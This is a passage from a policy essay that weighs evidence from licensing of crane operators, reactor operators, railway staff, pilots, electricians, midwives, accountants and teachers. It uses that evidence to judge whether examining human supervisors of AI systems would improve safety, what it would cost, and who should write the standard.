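OSHA came to see certification as a starting point. Under the 2010 rule, employers' separate duty to make sure operators were competent would have ended once certification became compulsory. OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018) records that many in the industry considered this a step backwards in safety and compared the certificate to a learner's permit. A standard test cannot reproduce every site, and the employer usually knows more than the examiner about the crane and the lift. OSHA kept the employer's duty. Without that duty, certification might have weakened safety, because a test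 of typical work would have replaced an assessment for the actual job. An AI scheme would run the same risk if it let hospitals stop assessing staff who had passed a national examination.

### Reactor operators after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island nuclear accident shows that a licensing examination can give false reassurance. On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Pennsylvania plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. The licensed operators saw the water level rising in a vessel called the pressuriser, concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

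Candidates from the plant had scored above the national average on the federal licensing examinations. But a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on the overall average, so passing did not show that an operator could handle this accident. Their training could not have prepared them for it, because the simulator could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell, as happened in the accident.

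The President's Commission on the accident, often called the Kemeny Commission, concluded that the regulator's role in monitoring training "contributes little and may actually aggravate the problem". The regulator, the NRC, had few staff for this work, many without power plant experience, and did little more than run fairly routine examinations and spot checks. Easy examinations could make training worse because plant owners tended to treat a pass as proof that their training was good enough, which left them little reason to improve it.

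The industry then created a body to accredit its training programmes, and simulators became much more realistic. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the industry, judges in *Nuclear Worker Training* that the new training rules brought "positive safety improvements". Reactors became more reliable, and unplanned automatic shutdowns became far less common during the 1980s.

But plant owners also redesigned control rooms, rewrote emergency procedures and added instruments in the same years. Every commercial reactor in the country went through these changes at roughly the same time, so no group of plants got the new equipment without the new training. Better training plausibly prevented accidents, since operators had plainly misunderstood what was happening in 1979, but nobody can tell from the national record how many.

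### Railway engineers, dispatchers and signal staff

American railway engineers have needed certification since the early 1990s, but the requirement applied nationwide, so there is again no obvious comparison group. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, has published an estimate of what certification would achieve for two other railway jobs.

Dispatchers decide which trains may use which track and keep trains away from people working on it. In May 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration required railways to train and test dispatchers and certify them for up to three years at a time. A dispatcher who broke certain safety rules could lose the certificate, generally for 30 days the first time. The agency's *Certification of Dispatchers* (2024) reviewed five years of accidents and estimated that the rule would prevent 30% of those that dispatchers had caused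 or probably caused, and 10% of those to which they might have contributed.

These percentages are forecasts, and the benefits look small even if they are accurate. FRA valued the benefits at $0.6 million over ten years, compared with costs of $5.4 million. If preventing 10% to 30% of the relevant accidents is worth $0.6 million, preventing all of them would be worth about $2 million to $6 million. Even certification that prevented all of them might therefore barely have covered its costs, because dispatchers cause few of the accidents FRA could count. FRA made a similar calculation for a companion rule on staff who maintain signals, with benefits of $2.9 million and costs of $9.4 million.

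FRA adopted both rules in 2024, noting that its accident forms leave out expenses such as clean-up, environmental damage and delays. In May 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) proposed rescinding the signal rule, saying the expected benefits do not justify the expected costs, and it proposed the same for the dispatcher rule. The agency used its 2024 estimates but gave less weight to benefits it had not measured, under a new presidential administration that had ordered it to cut regulation.

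The unions object to the change. TTD (2026), the transport department of the AFL-CIO union federation, argues that railway safety "should not be judged only by short-term cost calculations". The Association of American Railroads (2026), in joint comments with three other industry groups, replies that the uncounted savings exist only if certification prevents accidents. The groups add that none of the accidents FRA relied on involved a release of hazardous material, and that other federal rules already require railways to train dispatchers and check their work.

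The railways' best argument is the one about existing training, because a certificate adds less when its holders would have taken most of the training anyway. Their accident statistics are less persuasive. Train collisions per million train-miles have fallen by 65.5% since 2000, and the railways partly credit automatic braking systems, which now cover about 58,000 miles of route. A falling accident rate does not show how many of the remaining accidents a certificate would prevent, just as Ontario's falling death rate did not show how many deaths the licence had prevented.

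In mid-August 2026, the railways were still urging FRA to make the rescission final. The agency had stopped reviewing railways' certification programmes and was not enforcing the deadlines, so neither rule had much practical effect. Researchers can probably no longer find out whether the 30% forecast was right.

### The 1,500-hour rule for airline first officers

A credential can also require experience. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, after the captain responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up. Fifty people died. Congress passed a law the following year, and since 2013 co-pilots at American airlines have generally needed 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250. Graduates of approved university courses need as few as 1,000 hours, and former military pilots need 750.

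The required number of flight hours had little to do with the accident, since both Colgan pilots had flown more than 2,000 hours. Supporters of the rule point out that American airlines then went more than nine years without a passenger dying in an accident, but over four of those years passed before the rule took effect. The same law also led to new limits on pilots' working hours and better training in stall recovery, which was much more closely related to what had gone wrong.

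In a series of projects called the Pilot Source Study, researchers at universities that train pilots have tested whether the extra hours help. The first, in 2010, compared the backgrounds of 2,156 new pilots at regional airlines with their performance in the airlines' own training. Pilots who arrived with 500 to 1,000 hours did best. A later round, which included pilots hired under the new rule, also found little evidence that more hours make a better first officer. Many pilots build hours by teaching beginners in small aircraft in good weather, and the thousandth hour of this may teach them little about flying an airliner.

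These studies have two main weaknesses. Before 2013, airlines could choose which low-hour pilots to hire, and they presumably chose the most promising. Success in training is also only a proxy for avoiding accidents, which were too rare for the studies to measure. The universities also have an interest in the findings, because lower minimums for their graduates make their courses more attractive. Still, there is no good evidence that raising the minimum from 250 hours to 1,500 made passengers safer.

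The AI scheme might require senior supervisors to have a longer record of practice, but a remote operator could spend 1,500 hours watching vehicles that never do anything strange. Students in the Berlin spacecraft simulations learned more from experiencing a single failure than they had from being told to expect one. Counting the failures a supervisor has handled, in a simulator if necessary, would therefore measure experience better than counting hours.

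### When a credential leaves too few people

A credential can cause accidents if it makes qualified people scarce. The classic example is *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received* (Carroll and Gaston, 1981), which linked restrictive licensing of electricians to deaths by electrocution. *Does occupational licensing protect the public?*, from the advocacy group Empower Mississippi, explains that where licensing leaves fewer electricians, there are more electrocutions, apparently because some people who can't find or afford an electrician do the wiring themselves. The same research reportedly found that places with fewer plumbers had higher retail sales of plumbing supplies per house.

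The plumbing sales are decent evidence that people do more of their own repairs when tradesmen are scarce. The evidence linking that scarcity to deaths is weaker. A rural state may have few electricians and also many farm workers who touch overhead power lines, so states with fewer electricians could have more electrocutions even if no householder had ever rewired a socket. Comparing places cannot rule this out, and a natural experiment would be much more convincing.

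Licensing could also protect electricians while endangering their customers. According to an article published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, electricians training for a licence spend about 10% of class time on health and safety. If that training works, a study of injuries at work would show a benefit from licensing, even if licensing also led to more electrocutions at home.

Another, newer study of midwives, Kiser (2024), used a better design to test the effect of supply. It examined American births from 1989 to 2021, as various states began to license midwives who are not nurses. Licensing gave mothers more choice, and home births rose by 20% to 30%, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. This does not contradict the result on electricians, because a licence can either shrink an occupation that was open to everyone or open up one that the law had restricted.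 But it shows that moving thousands of people from one kind of service to another need not change how many come to harm.

Cox and Foster, in a review for the Federal Trade Commission, suggest that licensing may work best where customers cannot judge quality, a mistake could do serious harm, and lawsuits and reputation offer too little protection. They give emergency health care as an example. Many people affected by AI supervision are in that position. A patient in an emergency queue does not choose the nurse who oversees the software that ranks patients, and probably does not know the software exists.

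A shortage of qualified people would have a different effect in AI supervision, because the people affected by a system can't supervise it themselves. Organisations might instead give too few qualified supervisors too much to check. Suppose ten benefits officers each check 100 of an AI system's refusals a day and catch half of the errors. A new examination disqualifies four of them. The remaining six are better than average and catch 60% of the errors in the files they check, but they can still check only 100 files each. If the system still refuses 1,000 claims a day, 400 refusals go out unchecked, and the office catches 36% of all errors instead of 50%.

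Staff might also turn to tools that the rule does not cover. A doctor who can't use the hospital's scan-reading software because nobody qualified is on shift could upload the scan to a general chatbot on her phone. This would be a closer parallel to amateur wiring than anything that happens inside the official system, and a regulator would have trouble detecting it. Both problems are easier to avoid if the rule forbids running the system without enough qualified supervisors and takes effect only once enough people have passed the exam.

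### The cases side by side

| Case | What the rule required | Outcome | Estimated effect | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US midwives, 1900–1940 | Licence | Deaths of mothers | 7% to 8% lower | Strong: many places changed at different times |
| US non-nurse midwives, 1989–2021 | Licence that widened choice | Home births and health | 20% to 30% more home births, little sign of a health effect | Fairly strong: states changed at different times |
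| Ontario crane operators | Training and licence | Deaths | Nearly 81% lower | Weak: no comparison group |
| California crane operators | Certification | Deaths and injuries over three years | 80% and 57% lower | Weak: small numbers, no comparison group |
| US crane operators | Certification, with other safety rules | Deaths in construction | No detectable change from the existing trend | Moderate: long record, but gradual adoption |
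| US reactor operators after 1979 | Better training, accreditation and examinations | Reactor safety | Improvement, but no separate estimate for training | Weak: many reforms at once |
| US railway engineers | Certification | Accidents | No estimate found | None |
| US railway dispatchers | Certification | Accidents that dispatchers caused | 30% fewer | Forecast only |
| US railway signal staff | Certification | Value of accidents avoided over ten years | $2.9 million | Forecast only |
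| US airline first officers | 1,500 flying hours, with exceptions | Performance in airline training | No clear gain from more hours | Moderate for training, weak for accidents |
| US electricians | Licence | Electrocutions | Higher where licensing leaves fewer electricians | Weak: compares places that differ in other ways |

The studies with the weakest designs report the largest reductions. This is common in safety research, because simple comparisons don't separate the credential's effect from other improvements. A systematic review cited by the National Safety Council found little evidence that certification alone measurably reduces injuries. For an AI examination, a single-digit percentage reduction in harm is more realistic than 80%, and the examination could have no effect.

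### How closely AI supervision resembles these jobs

Early midwifery is the only case where strongly designed research found a clear benefit, so any explanation of what makes a credential succeed is partly guesswork. But several things about the job probably helped. Childbirth did not change from year to year. Its main dangers, such as infection and heavy bleeding, were well known, and a course could teach midwives to wash their hands and to know when to send for a doctor. A midwife usually learned within days whether the mother had survived.

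Crane operation has most of these features too. The physics of a tipping crane doesn't change, the common causes of death are familiar, operators take a practical test, and a bad lift goes wrong in seconds. Yet the national rule had no detectable effect, most likely because many operators were already certified or competent, whereas many midwives had barely been trained. First officers in 2013 already had commercial licences, and dispatchers had their employers' training. The benefit a credential can bring seems to depend heavily on how poorly the people it excludes or retrains would otherwise have done the job.

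By this standard, a new examination would probably do little for radiologists, because their profession has already screened them. It would be easy to write, though, since their task is fairly stable and the software's common mistakes are known. Radiologists get slow feedback, since a tumour that both they and the software missed may come to light a year later.

Many managers of software agents, by contrast, have had no training in supervision of any kind, so a good course could make a large difference, as it did for midwives. But their work changes with every new model, and the worst failures may be ones nobody has seen before. An examination could pass managers who are unprepared for such failures, like the operators at Three Mile Island, who had scored well on the failures their examiners had thought of. Marking how candidates investigate an unfamiliar fault would reduce this risk.

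The benefits officer has a more stable task, because the rules on missed interviews rarely change, but she lacks feedback. If she approves a wrong refusal and the claimant doesn't appeal, she never finds out, and neither do the examiners who decided what she needed to know. An employer could provide feedback by having a second officer recheck a random sample of her decisions each month.

Examinations are probably most promising for remote operators of driverless vehicles. Road hazards are familiar, a simulator can reproduce them, and a bad decision usually becomes obvious within minutes. The occupation is also new, so fewer people have learned it by other means. A government that wanted to try one examination before requiring more could sensibly start with this group.

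Whichever job it chose, the government could test whether the requirement works by randomly assigning companies or regions start dates spread over two years and leaving the rules on equipment and staffing unchanged in the meantime. Legislators acting after a disaster will be reluctant to make half the country wait, but there will be too few training places and examiners at first anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to allocate them.

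Researchers should measure the result with planted errors, which give an answer much sooner than deaths do. If they relied on deaths, they might have to wait as long as the crane industry has. If supervisors without the credential catch 50% of planted errors and supervisors with it catch 60%, about 400 planted errors in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, though researchers would need more if a few people handled most of the cases. Catching a planted error is not the same as preventing a death, so the regulator should also keep counting near misses and injuries in both groups while some companies are still waiting for their start date.

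## What a credential costs, and who sets the syllabus

A trial could show that qualified supervisors catch more errors, but a government would still have to decide whether the improvement was worth its cost. Economists who have studied that trade-off in other licensed occupations have often found higher prices or pay without an improvement in the quality of the work.

### How a requirement raises prices

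A compulsory credential requires people to spend time and money before they can enter an occupation, so some choose other work. With fewer people available for the same jobs, wages rise, and customers or employers cover the difference. The requirement is worth having only if it improves the work enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

Suppose a licence raises the price of a repair from £100 to £110. Customers gain only if the average repair becomes worth over £10 more to them. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) estimated that customers' higher valuation of licensed work offsets about 80% of the price increase. In this example, customers would pay £10 more for a repair worth about £8 more to them.

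American states license different jobs. Arizona licenses electricians, for instance, while New Mexico does not. Kleiner and Soltas used this variation to compare occupations across states, allowing for general differences between states and between occupations. Licensing all of an occupation's workers, rather than none, raised wages by 15% and reduced employment by 29%. It also reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%. Workers bore 70% of that loss, because their higher wages made up for only about 60% of what the required training cost them.

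The calculation leaves out harm to anyone except the worker and the customer. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that such harm, for example to people walking past a building site, could justify a licence. Poor AI supervision can also harm third parties. A hospital hires the nurse who oversees its emergency-queue software, but the patient suffers if she misses an error, so the hospital may pay too little for a good supervisor.

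The estimates also come from occupations that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers valued licensing more in occupations that more states license. Extending that trend to jobs that every state licenses, such as medicine, suggests that licensing them does more good than harm. This can't be tested directly, because no state has unlicensed doctors for comparison, but it is a reason not to apply the 12% loss to every licence.

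### Long courses and short examinations

The 12% figure is also an average across very different requirements. An American lorry driver has to pass a medical, a knowledge test and a road test, while an electrician may need several years of classes and apprenticeship. A course of a few hours followed by an examination is much closer to what the lorry driver has to do.

Accountancy provides unusually clear evidence about longer study. Americans used to need 120 semester hours of university courses, usually four years' work, to become certified public accountants. Between 1983 and the mid-2010s, every state raised this to 150 hours, in effect a fifth year, and candidates still had to pass the same national examination. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) used the states' different starting dates as a natural experiment.

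The extra year reduced the number of first-time examination candidates by 15%. There were fewer weak candidates, who failed all four parts at one sitting, but also fewer strong ones, who passed all four. Barrios then used online résumés to compare the careers of more than 23,000 accountants. Those who had studied for the extra year were promoted no faster and stayed no longer with their firms, and their written job descriptions were no better.

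Promotion is an indirect measure of whether an accountant catches false figures, and people may leave failures off a résumé. But the rule might in fact have achieved little, because most states did not require the additional courses to be in accounting or business, so a candidate could fill the year with almost anything. Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2024), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, also found that the drop in entry was 13% greater among minority candidates than among others.

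The best comparison for a short AI examination is the test that many American states introduced for new schoolteachers. *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2008) tracks what happened as states adopted these tests, using four national surveys between 1987 and 2000 that each covered nearly 5,000 school districts. Teachers' pay rose by 3% to 5%. Newly hired teachers did not come from more selective universities, and there was only weak evidence that more of them had a degree in the subject they taught.

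Angrist and Guryan explain how a test can fail to improve a workforce even if it measures something useful. It rejects some good applicants by mistake and discourages others who could get attractive jobs elsewhere. A software engineer who could manage AI agents might decide that an extra examination isn't worth the trouble. The teaching tests also screened out few people, since about 87% of candidates passed the most widely used one in 1997.

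Angrist and Guryan call their quality measures "proxies at best", and a degree from a famous university doesn't make someone good at teaching nine-year-olds. The tests could have improved teaching in ways the surveys missed. Besides raising pay, the tests reduced the share of new teachers who were Hispanic by about two percentage points, at a time when only about 5% were Hispanic. An AI examination in difficult English could likewise exclude a nurse who reads scans well but learned English as an adult.

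Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied home services such as painting and renovation, where licensing rules combine study, examinations and other conditions. An earlier version of the paper describes more than a million requests for work on an online platform. The researchers found that where the rules were stricter, fewer tradespeople bid for each job and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to return.

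Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their data could miss rare accidents, long-term dangers and harm to other people. For example, a customer can see that a wall is badly painted, but not that the wiring behind it will start a fire years later. Such risks are the main reasons for examining AI supervisors, so the study is better evidence about the cost of strict rules than about their effect on safety.

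### The bill for 200 supervisors

The AI Driver's Licence proposal estimates that its course and examination would take 5 to 12 hours. Suppose an employer has 200 supervisors who each work 1,600 hours a year and cost £30 an hour, including pension and payroll taxes. A radiologist would cost far more. Suppose also that the examination fee is £110, the price of BCS's ethics award before tax, and that the longer course is 12 weeks of full-time study at 35 hours a week.

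| | 5 hours | 12 hours | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid time for each supervisor | £150 | £360 | £12,600 |
| Examination fee for each supervisor | £110 | £110 | £110 |
| Total for 200 supervisors | £52,000 | £94,000 | £2.54 million |
| Share of the year's staffing cost | 0.5% | 1% | 26% |

The short courses are cheap compared with the £9.6 million the employer spends on supervisors each year. The 12-week course is expensive even before tuition fees, and it would take up 84,000 working hours, as many as 52 supervisors work in a year. Unless the employer hired replacements, the systems would get much less supervision during the course.

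Adding a practical test to the short courses would cost another £72,000 if each candidate spent four hours on it with two assessors, and everyone's time cost £30 an hour. That is still a small part of the staffing bill, and far less than the £210,000 it would cost to extend the courses by one week.

But the effect on pay could matter more than the fees. If a short examination raised supervisors' pay as much as testing raised teachers' pay, the employer would spend an extra £288,000 to £480,000 a year. If serious failures cost £5 million each and happen once every ten years, they cost an average of £500,000 a year. A 12-hour course that prevented 10% of them would save £50,000 a year. The course would cost about £38,000 a year if the employer repeated it every five years and trained 40 new recruits each year. If pay also rose by 3%, the course would have to prevent about 65% of the failures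 to cover both costs.

The employer's bill overstates the cost to society, because most of a pay rise goes to the supervisors. Pay might rise less than it did for teachers if the employer trained its existing staff during working hours, since nobody would have to pay for a course before getting a job. But requiring people to take the 12-week course at their own expense would discourage applicants much as the fifth year discouraged accountants.

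### Whether there is settled knowledge to examine

Even a cheap course is a waste of money if its content is wrong, and the computing profession has argued for decades about whether its knowledge is settled enough to test. In 1998, Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing researchers and practitioners, opposed licensing in 1999 because it considered the idea premature and doubted that licences would make software more reliable. In 2000 it also withdrew from a project with another professional society to define what software engineers should know, because the project had become closely tied to licensing.

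Some opponents objected to the examination itself. To qualify as professional engineers, candidates would normally have to pass a general engineering paper, with questions on subjects such as thermodynamics that most programmers never use. The critics included John Knight and Nancy Leveson, both specialists in safety-critical software. Like the supporters, they wanted safer software, but they doubted that this kind of licence would produce it.

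The national council of state engineering boards introduced a specialised software examination in 2013. The first five sittings attracted 81 candidates in total, and the council dropped the examination after April 2019. Most American software engineers could work without a licence and few employers asked for one, so they had little reason to take it. The failure is therefore better evidence of weak demand than of poor questions. A voluntary AI examination could face the same problem, and about 16 candidates a sitting are too few to show whether a question is fair or a pass mark is sensible.

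Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI development lacks four things that make ethical principles effective in medicine: common aims and duties to the people served, a long professional history with established norms, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, but an AI developer may work for a company whose interests conflict with those of the people its system affects.

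Mittelstadt still suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, partly to build the profession that the field lacks. His objection applies more to some supervisors than to others. A nurse who oversees ranking software already belongs to a profession with a duty to patients and a body that can discipline her. A manager of software agents may have neither, and a course in ethical principles would not provide either.

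Bryan Choi, a legal scholar, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care, since the field is new and its members don't agree on standards. Sharma replies in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that these are reasons to create a profession, because doing so would force the field to mature. She may be right about the long run, because professions often develop their standards after they organise. But an examination needs correct answers when candidates sit it. If the examiners back a method that the field abandons two years later, candidates who failed because of it will have lost jobs for no good reason.

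The problem is smaller for supervisors than for engineers. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a frontier model will behave safely, so an examination on building one would include a lot of opinion. A supervisor needs to know how her system tends to fail, how many outputs to sample, when to stop it and whom to tell. The research on automation bias and the arithmetic of sampling are settled enough to test people on. A particular product's weaknesses are also a matter of evidence, if its manufacturer has tested it properly and will share the results. Examiners could leave out questions on which experts disagree, such as how to interpret a model's account of its own reasoning, or give marks for understanding the disagreement.

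### Who could write the standard

Governments have the authority to require a common standard, and China's standard for AI trainers shows that a state can write graded examinations for AI work. China added AI trainer to its official list of occupations in 2020 and issued a national skills standard for it in 2021. The standard has five levels. Candidates take a theory paper and a practical assessment, each with a pass mark of 60 out of 100, and those seeking the top two levels also go before a review panel. The standard is a certification rather than a licence, and it covers a different job from supervising a critical system, since AI trainers mostly label data and test or adjust systems.

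A standard can go out of date quickly. The 2021 standard came out about a year before ChatGPT, which changed the work of many people who train and test AI systems. A government can also choose a syllabus for political reasons. A ministry that buys a benefits system and writes the examination for the system's supervisors may prefer questions about following procedure to questions about challenging the ministry.

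A professional body such as BCS has members who know the work, and it can revise a syllabus without waiting for a legislature. But its members may gain from making entry difficult, and the body earns fees from the credential it recommends. A standards body such as CEN involves a wider range of groups, including companies, governments and sometimes consumer groups. However, agreement takes time, and large companies can more easily afford to send staff to years of committee meetings than a patients' charity can.

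Private certifiers have moved faster. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership organisation that began in data protection, launched its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certification in 2024. The multiple-choice examination covers AI law, risk and governance, which would help a hospital's compliance officer more than the nurse watching the queue. A certifier funded by fees needs candidates, so it has reason to keep its examination useful to employers but also to avoid making it too hard. If the law accepted certificates from several competing bodies, many employers would choose the quickest. A regulator could prevent this by setting one pass mark and auditing every certifier against it.

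AI companies know the most about their own products, but they also want to sell them. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. Using AI well is a different skill from catching its mistakes, and a developer has little commercial reason to fill a course with its product's worst failures. Regulators could require developers to disclose their test results and known faults, then have someone else write the exam questions.

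Britain has considered a similar choice for people who provide AI assurance, or independent checks on whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British market at more than 524 companies, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and calls it "nascent but growing". Anyone can sell these checks, so a customer may struggle to tell a careful assessor from a bad one. That difficulty is the usual economic argument for certification, and the department explored professional certification as one option.

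The department planned for a group from industry and other organisations to start by developing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework as groundwork for a profession. That order is sensible for a young field, since examiners would otherwise be testing skills that nobody had agreed on. However, the plan concerns assessors, who can spend weeks on a system that a supervisor has to judge in a minute. Its future is also less certain now that the Starmer government, which published the roadmap, has left office.

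### Keeping competitors out

Whoever writes the standard could use it against rivals. Dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board. When beauticians and other businesses began whitening teeth for less money, the board sent letters ordering them to stop. In 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is not immune from competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

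Critics made the same kind of accusation about AI in 2023, after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. They suspected that a leading company wanted rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Altman proposed licensing companies and their models, but a rule about supervisors could also put smaller companies at a disadvantage. Keeping one qualified person on duty at all hours takes about five people working 35 hours a week. A large developer could train five of its existing staff, while a start-up might have to hire five people before it had any customers.

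Established workers can also use licensing to protect themselves. Kleiner and Soltas point out that people already in an occupation often support licensing, which makes sense if the law exempts them and only newcomers have to pay for training. Such an exemption would be particularly harmful in AI supervision, because nobody now watching critical systems would have to take the examination. A professional body that wants a hard examination for future supervisors but none for its current members deserves suspicion.

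Sharma recognises the danger of professional protectionism and spends part of her article countering it. Her exemption for non-commercial work would leave part of the field open to people without a licence. She also argues that a profession would shift control of AI design from companies to engineers, who would owe duties to the public. On this view, a licence would weaken the large companies that critics expect it to benefit.

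That is a reasonable answer to the fear that one company will capture the rules, and Sharma thinks government regulators are vulnerable to the same pressure. It is a weaker answer to the fear that engineers will keep others out, as the dentists tried to do. The exemption for non-commercial work doesn't help a start-up that wants to sell its product.

A law on AI supervisors could limit the risk by giving people outside the industry, such as patients and benefit claimants, a majority on the body that sets the pass mark. It could also require the body to publish its pass rates and its reasons for any new requirement. If the body proposed requiring a computing degree of every candidate, for example, it would need evidence that supervisors with such degrees catch more errors. An experienced nurse without one could then ask to see that evidence before the rule disqualified her from the job.
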